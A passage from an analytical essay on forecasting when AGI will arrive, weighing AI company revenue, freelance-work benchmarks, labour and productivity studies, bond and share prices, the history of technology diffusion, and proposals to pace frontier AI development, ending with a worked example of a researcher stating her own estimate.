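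Growth has not followed Erdil's path so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue has therefore doubled nearly four times since the end of 2024. On Erdil's path, growth should have slowed from tripling each year to roughly 30% a year, but it sped up. He could answer that the slowdown will start later, but he would then need a reason to expect it at any particular time.

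One possible reason, according to You and Bye, is that coding agents became good enough for much more work around the end of 2025, and the resulting burst of growth may already be fading. Similarly, after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only tripled in 2024. How long the slowdown lasts would depend on how soon AI becomes good enough for another large kind of work.

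*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year. Anthropic has also warned investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply, but this isn't much evidence, because companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to include such warnings.

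The revenue figures depend on how they are calculated. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscriptions. This gave $81 billion at the end of October, while four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, therefore puts OpenAI at $50 billion, or $70 billion by Anthropic's method. By that method, the two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $150 billion this autumn. Starting from that total moves the dates in the first two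 rows by less than four months.

### What revenue leaves out

When prices fall, revenue can understate how much work AI does. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. In November the company cut the price of its top model by a fifth, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices affect Erdil's $20 trillion threshold even more, because that figure is what people now earn for remote work. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the pay, full automation would bring in only $2 trillion, and revenue that tripled every year would reach that level in spring 2029, before the median estimate of our forecaster's colleagues.

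Erdil's comparison of chips with brains gives a partial answer, since it implies that AI would not be cheap when it first became able to do the work. But competition could push prices down soon afterwards, and revenue might never come close to the old wage bill.

Other omissions make the revenue dates too early. Some revenue doesn't come from replacing workers, such as the $20 a month someone pays to practise French. If only half of today's revenue pays for work that people would otherwise have done, revenue has to double one additional time before full automation. That adds about seven and a half months if revenue triples each year, or a year if it doubles. If the share is a tenth, the added time is two to three years.

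Revenue can also grow without any progress in what models can do. Suppose capabilities stopped improving in August 2027, after one more year of fast growth. You and Bye think AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry as more people took up the existing models. An extrapolation that treats all revenue growth as progress towards automating every job would then give a date for full automation even though it wasn't going to happen.

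A shortage of chips may also limit growth. Erdil calculated in 2025 that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip) or equivalent, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out. At that rate, earning $20 trillion a year would take two billion chips, when the world had a few million. Better models should raise revenue per chip, but companies already compete for computing power. Anthropic pays significantly more for it at short notice than under its multi-year contracts, and has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. During a shortage, revenue will understate demand.

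### Revenue in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has used revenue to support much earlier dates than Erdil's. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), it extrapolated from revenue of about $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year, which would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters admitted there was "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off. They gave it some weight anyway because AI could in principle do everything.

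Their newer method links revenue to capabilities instead of the calendar. As the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much the leading company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. If the answer were $1 trillion, Anthropic's $81 billion would have to grow 12.3-fold, which corresponds to

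15 × log₁₀ 12.3 ≈ 16 points,

or about 13 months of progress. If the answer were $10 trillion, it would take another year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from its tenfold pace, and put the current rate at five to seven times a year. At six times, the two thresholds are 17 and 32 months away.

Unlike a simple trend over time, this method can allow for slower construction of data centres, or for AI speeding up its own development. But revenue also depends on a company's profit margin and the share of its chips it uses to serve customers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was around $65 billion by then, according to Todd, although overall AI progress had run at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Our forecaster can't assume that AGI is closer just because revenue has beaten expectations. The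 group gives revenue less weight than its measure of how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is harder to say how much revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder.

The group's dates are also earlier than Erdil's because an Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone than the automation of all remote work.

### Finished freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid remote work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from experienced freelancers, in fields such as product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if human graders judge that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The graders agree with one another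 more than 94% of the time. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, according to Anthropic. The company's earlier models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, scored 17.9% and 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The best model's odds of success rose 27-fold in just over a year. If they kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 90% around September 2027. That date is probably too early, because the last projects may be much harder than the rest, but the result is strong evidence against the view that AI succeeds only on tests with an answer key.

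The projects still differ from most remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project also comes with a complete brief, so a high score is only weak evidence against Patel's argument about learning on the job.

A success rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients save 41.3% of what they spend, either. Suppose a project costs $200 if a freelancer does it. The client can try AI first for $10 but must spend $40 worth of time checking the result, and hires the freelancer if it fails. The average saving is

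0.413 × $200 − $50 ≈ $33,

or 16% of the price. At last year's 2.5%, the client would have lost $45 per project by trying. With these costs, AI is worth trying only once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, so a model can improve for years with no effect on the market and then start to affect it quite suddenly. Only the newest model is clearly above that line.

### Productivity and jobs

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed on some and not others. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, METR's February 2026 follow-up found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. These figures are probably too low, because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. The follow-up also came out months before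 today's best models.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled gained the most, while the best became slightly worse at satisfying customers. If the number of problems stayed the same, a 15% gain would let the company employ 13% fewer agents. The company might instead offer more support because it had become cheaper. A much larger fall in call-centre jobs would require systems that handle most calls without a person, which the study didn't test.

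Studies disagree about whether AI has affected the labor market so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined the payroll records of millions of US workers. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. It found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

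Both results could be right. Employers may stop hiring beginners well before they dismiss anyone, and that would barely show in an average over all ages. But both studies used data from before the coding agents of 2026, so our forecaster can learn little from either about current models.

AI's current effect on productivity is probably too small to see in national statistics. Workers used AI for about 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks had taken 5.7% of working time and AI made them 30% quicker, it would save about 1.7% of all working time. Spread over three years, that would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and ordinary ups and downs in the economy are larger.

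GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from AI, because it counts what they pay rather than what the service is worth to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that US chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month, more than 20 times the price of a $20 subscription. The figure is a forecast of survey answers, and respondents noted that a few heavy users raise the average. It shouldn't persuade anyone that AGI is near, because people valued search engines even more in 2019, and search engines had not automated most jobs. People then wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, roughly three times the AI forecast on an annual basis, though the studies used somewhat different methods, so the comparison is rough.

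### What interest rates and share prices show

Investors have more money at stake than forecasters do, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have argued since 2023 that bond prices show investors don't expect transformative AI soon. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* argues that people who expected to be far richer in 20 years would save less and borrow more so they could spend some of that wealth now. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also see little point in saving. Both groups would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, but long-term real rates were low in 2023.

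In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + θ*g*,

where *g* is the growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If θ is 1, each additional point of expected growth adds one point to the interest rate.

The effect is weaker when investors are unsure, because a bond's price averages over all the futures they consider possible. Suppose they expect growth of 2% a year but think there's a probability *p* that it will rise by Δ in ten years' time and stay there. With θ at 1, the yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond rises by

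−ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(−20Δ)) / 30.

| Growth after ten years | Rise in yield if *p* is 20% | Rise in yield if *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 30% a year | 0.7 points | 3.0 points |

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. An investor who agrees and gives that outcome a 20% chance would want a real yield only 0.3 percentage points higher. Government deficits or worries about central banks can easily move yields by that much. So low real rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but we can't tell from them whether investors give AGI a small chance or none.

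The argument also assumes that investors expect to share in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. An investor who is sure everyone else is wrong can't easily correct the price of a 30-year bond, because she may lose money for years before others agree. Market prices also aren't fully independent of forecasters' opinions, since investors read the same reports.

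Share prices in 2026 show that investors expect AI to be an enormous business. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market, 19 November, worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and think the company will be worth five times its revenue in ten years. It would then need revenue of

$1.75 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ / 5 ≈ $0.9 trillion,

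about 11 times its current rate, which takes growth of only 27% a year. Someone who thought AI would do all remote work by 2031 and that Anthropic would keep a large part of the revenue should consider the shares extremely cheap. But investors might expect AGI and still pay no more, because rivals could force prices down or governments could take much of the profit.

Spending on data centres is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments make sense if it expects several more years of rapid growth, even without AGI. Some of the industry's demand also comes from its own investors. As Ehsan notes, Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic and get part of the money back as spending on their cloud services. This makes sales of chips and cloud computing, including the Nvidia revenue that Erdil extrapolated, a less reliable sign of demand from final customers.

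### When weak effects count against an early date

The lack of any visible effect on GDP or employment, which sceptics sometimes cite, is little evidence that AGI is far off, because few people who expect AGI soon predicted a large effect by now. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and wrote in the same article that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. If both sides gave a 95% chance that 2026 would pass without a visible effect, neither should change their estimate much when it does.

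Weak effects are more informative where people have both the means and the motive to use AI. A hospital may make little use of it because it is waiting for regulators, but AI companies have the best models, staff who know how to use them and strong reasons to cut costs. If a company announces that its models can do any remote job and then keeps hiring accountants and recruiters at the old rate for two years, slow adoption is a poor explanation. Controlled trials are also useful because their participants have agreed to use AI. If a new model greatly speeds up willing users but few firms buy it, the problem is adoption, whereas if it barely helps those users, the model probably lacks something they need.

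Economic effects can also come late because a job changes little until AI can do nearly all of it. If AI does nine of a clerk's ten tasks but the tenth has to be done every hour, the office still needs a clerk on duty, and employment statistics will change little until AI can do the tenth too.

How much weight our forecaster should give AI revenue depends on how she thinks AGI will arrive. Erdil expects AI to automate much of the economy before AI development speeds up greatly, so on his view AGI can't be close while AI earns a small fraction of what workers do. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research first, inside a few companies. In that case, AGI could arrive while most offices still look much the same as today, and weak revenue would matter mainly if it left those companies unable to pay for chips.

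She and her colleagues can agree on a test for 2027. Suppose that if AGI is coming by 2030, the two companies' combined revenue has a 50% chance of at least tripling next year and a 10% chance of growing by less than half. If AGI isn't coming by then, the chances are 20% and 40%. If revenue at least triples, her probability of AGI by 2030 should rise from 20% to 38%, and theirs from 60% to 79%. If it grows by less than half, hers should fall to 6% and theirs to 27%.

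Before making the second change, they should check whether the price of computing power rose or fell. If it fell, customers probably didn't want much more AI. If it rose while revenue stalled, AI companies may have had more customers than they could serve, and the slow year would be much weaker evidence for a later AGI date.

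## How fast technologies and institutions have changed

Economies have usually taken decades to absorb a major technology, and people who expect AGI late often cite this history. Most of it is about how long people took to make good use of technology that already existed. AGI timelines are about when AGI will exist, so the history supports a late date only if slow adoption or regulation also holds back the companies trying to build it.

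### Barnett's three reasons

Matthew Barnett argued for shorter timelines in his podcast with Erdil, but in 2021 he had given three reasons to expect long ones. Most new technologies take decades to have wide effects. People also overestimate how general a new AI method is, as many scientists did in the 1950s and 1960s when they thought that mastering chess would solve other problems too. Finally, he expected governments to slow AI with regulation, as they had slowed nuclear power. He found it hard to see AI transforming the world within 50 years.

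The most important reply was that deployment lag does not delay AGI's invention, because the lag begins only once AGI exists. One reader defended counting it anyway, arguing that people can still intervene until a technology has wide effects. That is a sensible way to choose a date for planning, unless AGI could do great harm before most people had started using it. But it doesn't apply to our forecaster's 20%, which is her probability that AI will have an ability. She should keep that figure even if she is sure that employers would take 30 years to adopt AGI.

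Another critic thought the three reasons were too general, since they apply equally well to smartphones and reusable rockets. The critic added that someone who had used them in 1981 to predict a 50-year wait would have had only ten years left by 2021. Barnett answered that he was pointing out delays that existing forecasts had left out. He thought these delays would add a few decades to Cotra's 2020 forecast, which she based on the computing power of brains, but a reader who accepted his points about deployment and regulation had added about five years for them.

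On generality, critics replied that chess programs were built only to play chess, whereas language models learn from raw text and can apply what they learn to many tasks. Barnett had seen no way to make a descendant of GPT-3 run a company. Two years later he thought AI might do something very similar to a chief executive's job within about five years, and said he would largely rewrite that part of his argument. By the time of the podcast he expected growth above 5% a year between 2035 and 2040, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He gave up much of his most direct argument about what AI can do, though he still thought people underrated regulation.

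The debate about regulation was less conclusive. One reader argued that no country could afford to hold AI back, because rivals that allowed it would undercut its exports. Barnett replied that nuclear power could be ten times cheaper with suitable rules, yet no country had achieved this. The reader answered that even old, paid-off reactors produce electricity at $29 per megawatt-hour, while new solar plants produce it for as little as $31. If that comparison is fair, regulation can't be the only reason nuclear power is expensive, which makes nuclear power a weaker precedent for AI than Barnett thought.

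### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

The electric motor is the best-known case of a technology that spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the following decade.

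In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Long shafts wasted power, so manufacturers crowded their machines together on several floors. The first owners to switch to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy but changed little else. Later owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to abandon it.

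A bank that gives its clerks a chatbot but keeps all its old forms and approvals is like the factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. The comparison is weaker for AGI, because an AI as good as the best experts could plan the bank's reorganisation and carry out much of it, whereas a motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory.

Later research suggests that electricity was not unusually slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains why the benefits of technologies like electricity can be hard to see at first. Firms spend heavily on new processes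 and training, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment, so measured productivity is too low in the early years and too high later. AI's small effects today could therefore precede large gains, but we would see much the same effects if AI turned out to be a minor technology.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) uses this history to predict a slow effect from AI. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to 40 years, and guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would be about 16% larger after 30 years than without AI.

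Cowen's main reason is that people and institutions become the bottleneck as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress will depend on how quickly regulators can approve them. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and nine to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 13 years to 9.4, and even instant discovery would leave nine years of testing and approval.

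Cowen adds that in some kinds of work the weakest member of a team limits how well the whole team does, and that the weakest member will soon be the human. This argument is convincing as long as people stay on the team. If AI can do every job on it, people remain a bottleneck only where the law or the customer requires a person. None of Cowen's reasons depends on pessimism about future AI capabilities. He could accept the 60% estimate from our forecaster's colleagues and still expect growth of 2.5%.

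### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on this kind of history. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products separately, because each happens at its own speed. The table uses the four stages and examples in Narayanan's slides of the same title.

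| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what a useful product needs |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws have to change |

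The last stage can take longest because it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. It also points out that earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI does well, so the remaining delays often come from rules and other outside limits.

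Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", though many sceptics cite their view as if it predicted slow technical progress. They were puzzled when GPT-5's lukewarm reception won them new readers, since neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. So our forecaster can't use their essay to defend her 20%.

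One of their claims does bear on her estimate. In the September 2025 guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes "nowhere close" hard to defend now, although METR also judged that AI couldn't yet do the most important parts of the research alone.

Their position on self-improvement seems to have softened. In 2025 they held that their framework would still hold if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. At a conference in July 2026, Narayanan included the exception in the first of his three main points, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (*What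 will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026), he still presented AI as similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide.

If a theory is consistent with both good and bad models, it needs some other test. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* forecasters that the world of 2027 would look pretty much like that of 2025, but the lack of a visible effect on GDP or employment so far fits both sides' forecasts. How fast organisations change would be a better test of the two views. If large hospitals and law firms rebuilt their work around a new AI ability within a year of its release, that would be evidence against the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

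### The date of capability plus a lag

Both sides can write their forecasts in the same form:

date of impact = date of capability + lag.

Two of our forecaster's colleagues, Maya and Leo, both put the hazard of AGI at 21% a year, which gives a median at the end of 2029. Both define transformative AI as a doubling of the rate of technological progress. Maya expects this two years after AGI, because AI scientists can start work immediately. Leo thinks it will take 12 years, because people have to build laboratories, run trials and change laws. Maya's median for transformative AI is the end of 2031, and Leo's is the end of 2041. They agree about AI's abilities, so no benchmark result before AGI would narrow this ten-year gap.

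Adding medians like this is exact only if the lag is a fixed number of years. Suppose Leo is unsure of the lag and gives it a constant chance of ending each year, with a median of 12 years. His median for transformative AI then moves to the summer of 2043, because the lag could run far past 12 years but can't be less than zero. Averages add exactly, but forecasters rarely report them.

The formula also assumes that preparation begins when AGI arrives. Some of it can start earlier, and some may depend on an unrelated timetable. If a country's hospitals will not have usable electronic records before 2036, AI doctors can't make much difference there before 2036, whether the ability arrives in 2029 or 2032. For such cases a better formula is

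date of impact = the later of (capability date, readiness date) + remaining lag.

This explains how someone could read about a breakthrough and reasonably leave her date for transformative AI unchanged. But if firms spend the next ten years reorganising around weaker AI, they will be ready for AGI when it comes, so someone who expects AGI in 2038 should allow a shorter lag than someone who expects it in 2029.

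Slow adoption can also delay AGI itself. AI companies pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, and when few workplaces use AI, they have few records of its use to train on. If our forecaster thinks AGI requires years of such records, deployment lag belongs in her AGI forecast. She can't learn from the history of electricity whether AGI requires them.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

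Manufacturers had to make and install millions of motors, whereas a company can distribute a new AI model worldwide in moments. Barnett's readers made this point in 2021, and AI has since spread very quickly by some measures. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and four years after its release, more than a billion people use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. A count of users doesn't measure how much they use AI or what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors surveyed had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

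These figures are old, and the first one partly counts against the argument. The guide reports that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. Part of the delay that had looked like slow human habits was due to an awkward menu, a problem OpenAI removed in one release. Other delays, such as those due to medical licensing, won't disappear this way. AI companies' revenue growth is also better evidence of real use than the number of accounts.

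A more fundamental objection is that AGI would not be much like a motor. A factory had to change its layout to benefit from electricity, but a firm could give an AGI the job description it now gives a person. One of Barnett's critics compared AGI to a highly skilled immigrant, who could find work within weeks and might start a company instead of waiting for an employer. Barnett replied that large firms would want a long record of good performance before they trusted an AI with important decisions, because people have a lifetime's informal experience of how reliable other people are and almost none of how reliable AI is. His reply seems right for aircraft and surgery, but it is less persuasive for a start-up, which can take the risk and undercut its cautious rivals.

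Even very fast adoption might have limited effects at first. Another reader noted that Americans worked from home for an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020, and estimated that if AI took over all of that work in a single year, productivity would rise by about 29%. That would be an extraordinary gain for one year, but the rate of growth would rise lastingly only if AI also sped up research or physical production.

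The history applies least to AI companies' own research. An AI company invents the method, builds the product and employs the first users, so it can use a new model for AI research as soon as the model runs. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The figure shows that adoption at Anthropic has taken far less than 40 years, but it doesn't show how much faster the company works.

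The argument from past technologies is therefore much more relevant to Leo's 12 years than to our forecaster's 20%. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their strongest arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Someone persuaded by the arguments about speed might still expect AI to transform the world, but by 2045 instead of 2030.

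### Whether institutions will slow the laboratories

Laws can delay AGI as well as its effects if they cover the research itself. In 2021, one of Barnett's critics doubted that they would, because politicians get angry about the algorithms a company uses on the public but pay little attention to its internal experiments. By late 2026, the head of a leading AI company was asking for such laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that US legislation require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of self-improvement, and pace frontier AI generally. He wants the government to be able to block internal training and use of a model as well as its release.

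The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. AI companies have no adoption lag at this step, and the law would create a short one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If Congress agreed, one strict state could matter more to a forecast than the federal law.

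Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period.

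The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026) reports the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for SAR and 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for SAR and 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |

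A six-week pause can cause a delay of only two or three days because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them in January, and its competitors lose no time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on the announcement also pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow it down more than the pause. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply each time a better model appears, so the delays add up.

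None of this changes our forecaster's disagreement with her colleagues much. At their hazard rate of 21% a year, shifting the whole distribution three days later lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and shifting it five months later lowers it by about four points. For politics to explain a 40-point gap, she has to expect something much stronger than Amodei's proposals.

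Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A forecaster who gives a long international pause a 10% chance should barely move her median but put noticeably more probability on the 2040s.

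Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of $80 billion could be fined $2.4 billion, and losing its European customers would cost more, so developers have a strong reason to follow the rules. But a developer could keep a model out of Europe and still use it for research in California. These powers are therefore more likely to delay AI's effects in Europe than to delay AGI, unless the lost sales leave developers unable to afford their next models.

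Regulation can limit deployment, as California's treatment of driverless cars shows. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo calculates, from more than 270 million miles of driving, that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

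The regulators acted on a few alarming failures even though Waymo's average record was good, much as Barnett would have predicted. They will probably treat AI doctors and pilots the same way. But institutions aren't the only thing holding the technology back, because a car that drives into a construction site still needs improvement. The ban also didn't stop Waymo's engineers from working on the problem, although they now get less practice on freeways. A company that uses AI to write its own software can try again after a failure without California's permission.

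### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The question our forecaster put to her colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown, and they answered 60% to her 20%. To forecast what will actually happen, both sides have to allow for one. Suppose they all agree that if AGI would otherwise arrive by the end of 2030, there is a 40% chance that governments or companies will delay it beyond that date. Their forecasts of what will happen are then

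0.60 × 0.60 = 36% and 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%.

She and her peers differ by 40 points on one question (20% against 60%) and by 24 on the other (12% against 36%). Even if nobody changes their mind, the gap appears to be 48 points when she reports her 12% and they report their 60%, and 16 points when she reports her 20% and they report their 36%.

The 40% in this calculation is the chance of a slowdown in the cases where AGI is close, and forecasters can easily use the wrong figure here. Governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing fast and frightening people. Amodei himself proposed a speed limit because he thinks full self-improvement may be possible in the near future. If our forecaster gives a slowdown only a 10% chance in the cases where AGI is not close, her overall chance of a slowdown is

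0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 16%.

Applying that 16% to her 20% would give about 17%, when the right answer is 12%.

Slowdowns also matter for scoring forecasts. If a government stops frontier training for two years and 2030 ends without AGI, that outcome is weak evidence about who was right about the technology. Someone who had assumed no slowdown could fairly ask for the forecast to be set aside. But if nobody has defined a slowdown, a forecaster who was wrong about the technology could blame Anthropic's six weeks. Our forecaster and her colleagues could agree now to count only measures that delay AGI by more than six months in total. By Lifland's estimates, even a 90-day wait for every new model would delay AGI by too little to count.

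## Forming, stating and acting on a longer estimate

Ines, a policy researcher, gives a 15% chance that AI will fully automate remote work by the end of 2030. Her five closest colleagues give it 50%. She can examine this difference in six steps, and their order matters because the early steps change what the numbers mean.

### Working through one case

She and her colleagues start by agreeing on what they are forecasting. "Fully automate" could mean that employers have replaced people or only that they could, so the group chooses the second meaning. By 31 December 2030, AI must be able to do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2026, at least as well and as cheaply. They leave out 1% so that the forecast doesn't depend on clients who will insist on a person for legal or personal reasons.

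Ines's colleagues assumed, as Lifland et al. did, that nobody would slow AI down on purpose. Her 15% allowed for a slowdown. She thinks that if AI would otherwise pass the test by 2030, there is a 25% chance that governments or companies would delay it beyond that date. Her estimate without a slowdown is therefore 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%.

Next she writes her independent impression as a distribution. The forum post *Independent impressions* advises people to report this impression even when experts disagree with it, but to base decisions on their all-things-considered estimate. One purpose is to prevent information cascades, in which people copy earlier opinions and their own evidence never reaches anyone else.

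| Period | Ines's probability | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 7% | 4% |
| 2029–2030 | 13% | 7% |
| 2031–2034 | 20% | 7% |
| 2035–2044 | 25% | 5% |
| After 2044, or never | 35% | |

Her median is spring 2038. The last column helps her catch mistakes. If she had put only 10% on 2031–2034, her hazard would have fallen by half after 2030, and she would have needed a reason, such as a limit on chip spending.

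She then lists her reasons for expecting a late date and marks what each one concerns.

| Reason | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Models haven't shown that they can learn a job over several months | Capability |
| Time horizons on real work are much shorter than on benchmarks | Capability |
| Large firms will take years to trust AI with whole jobs | Adoption |
| Licensing rules will keep people in some professions | Adoption |
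| Slow sales could leave AI companies unable to pay for chips | Both |

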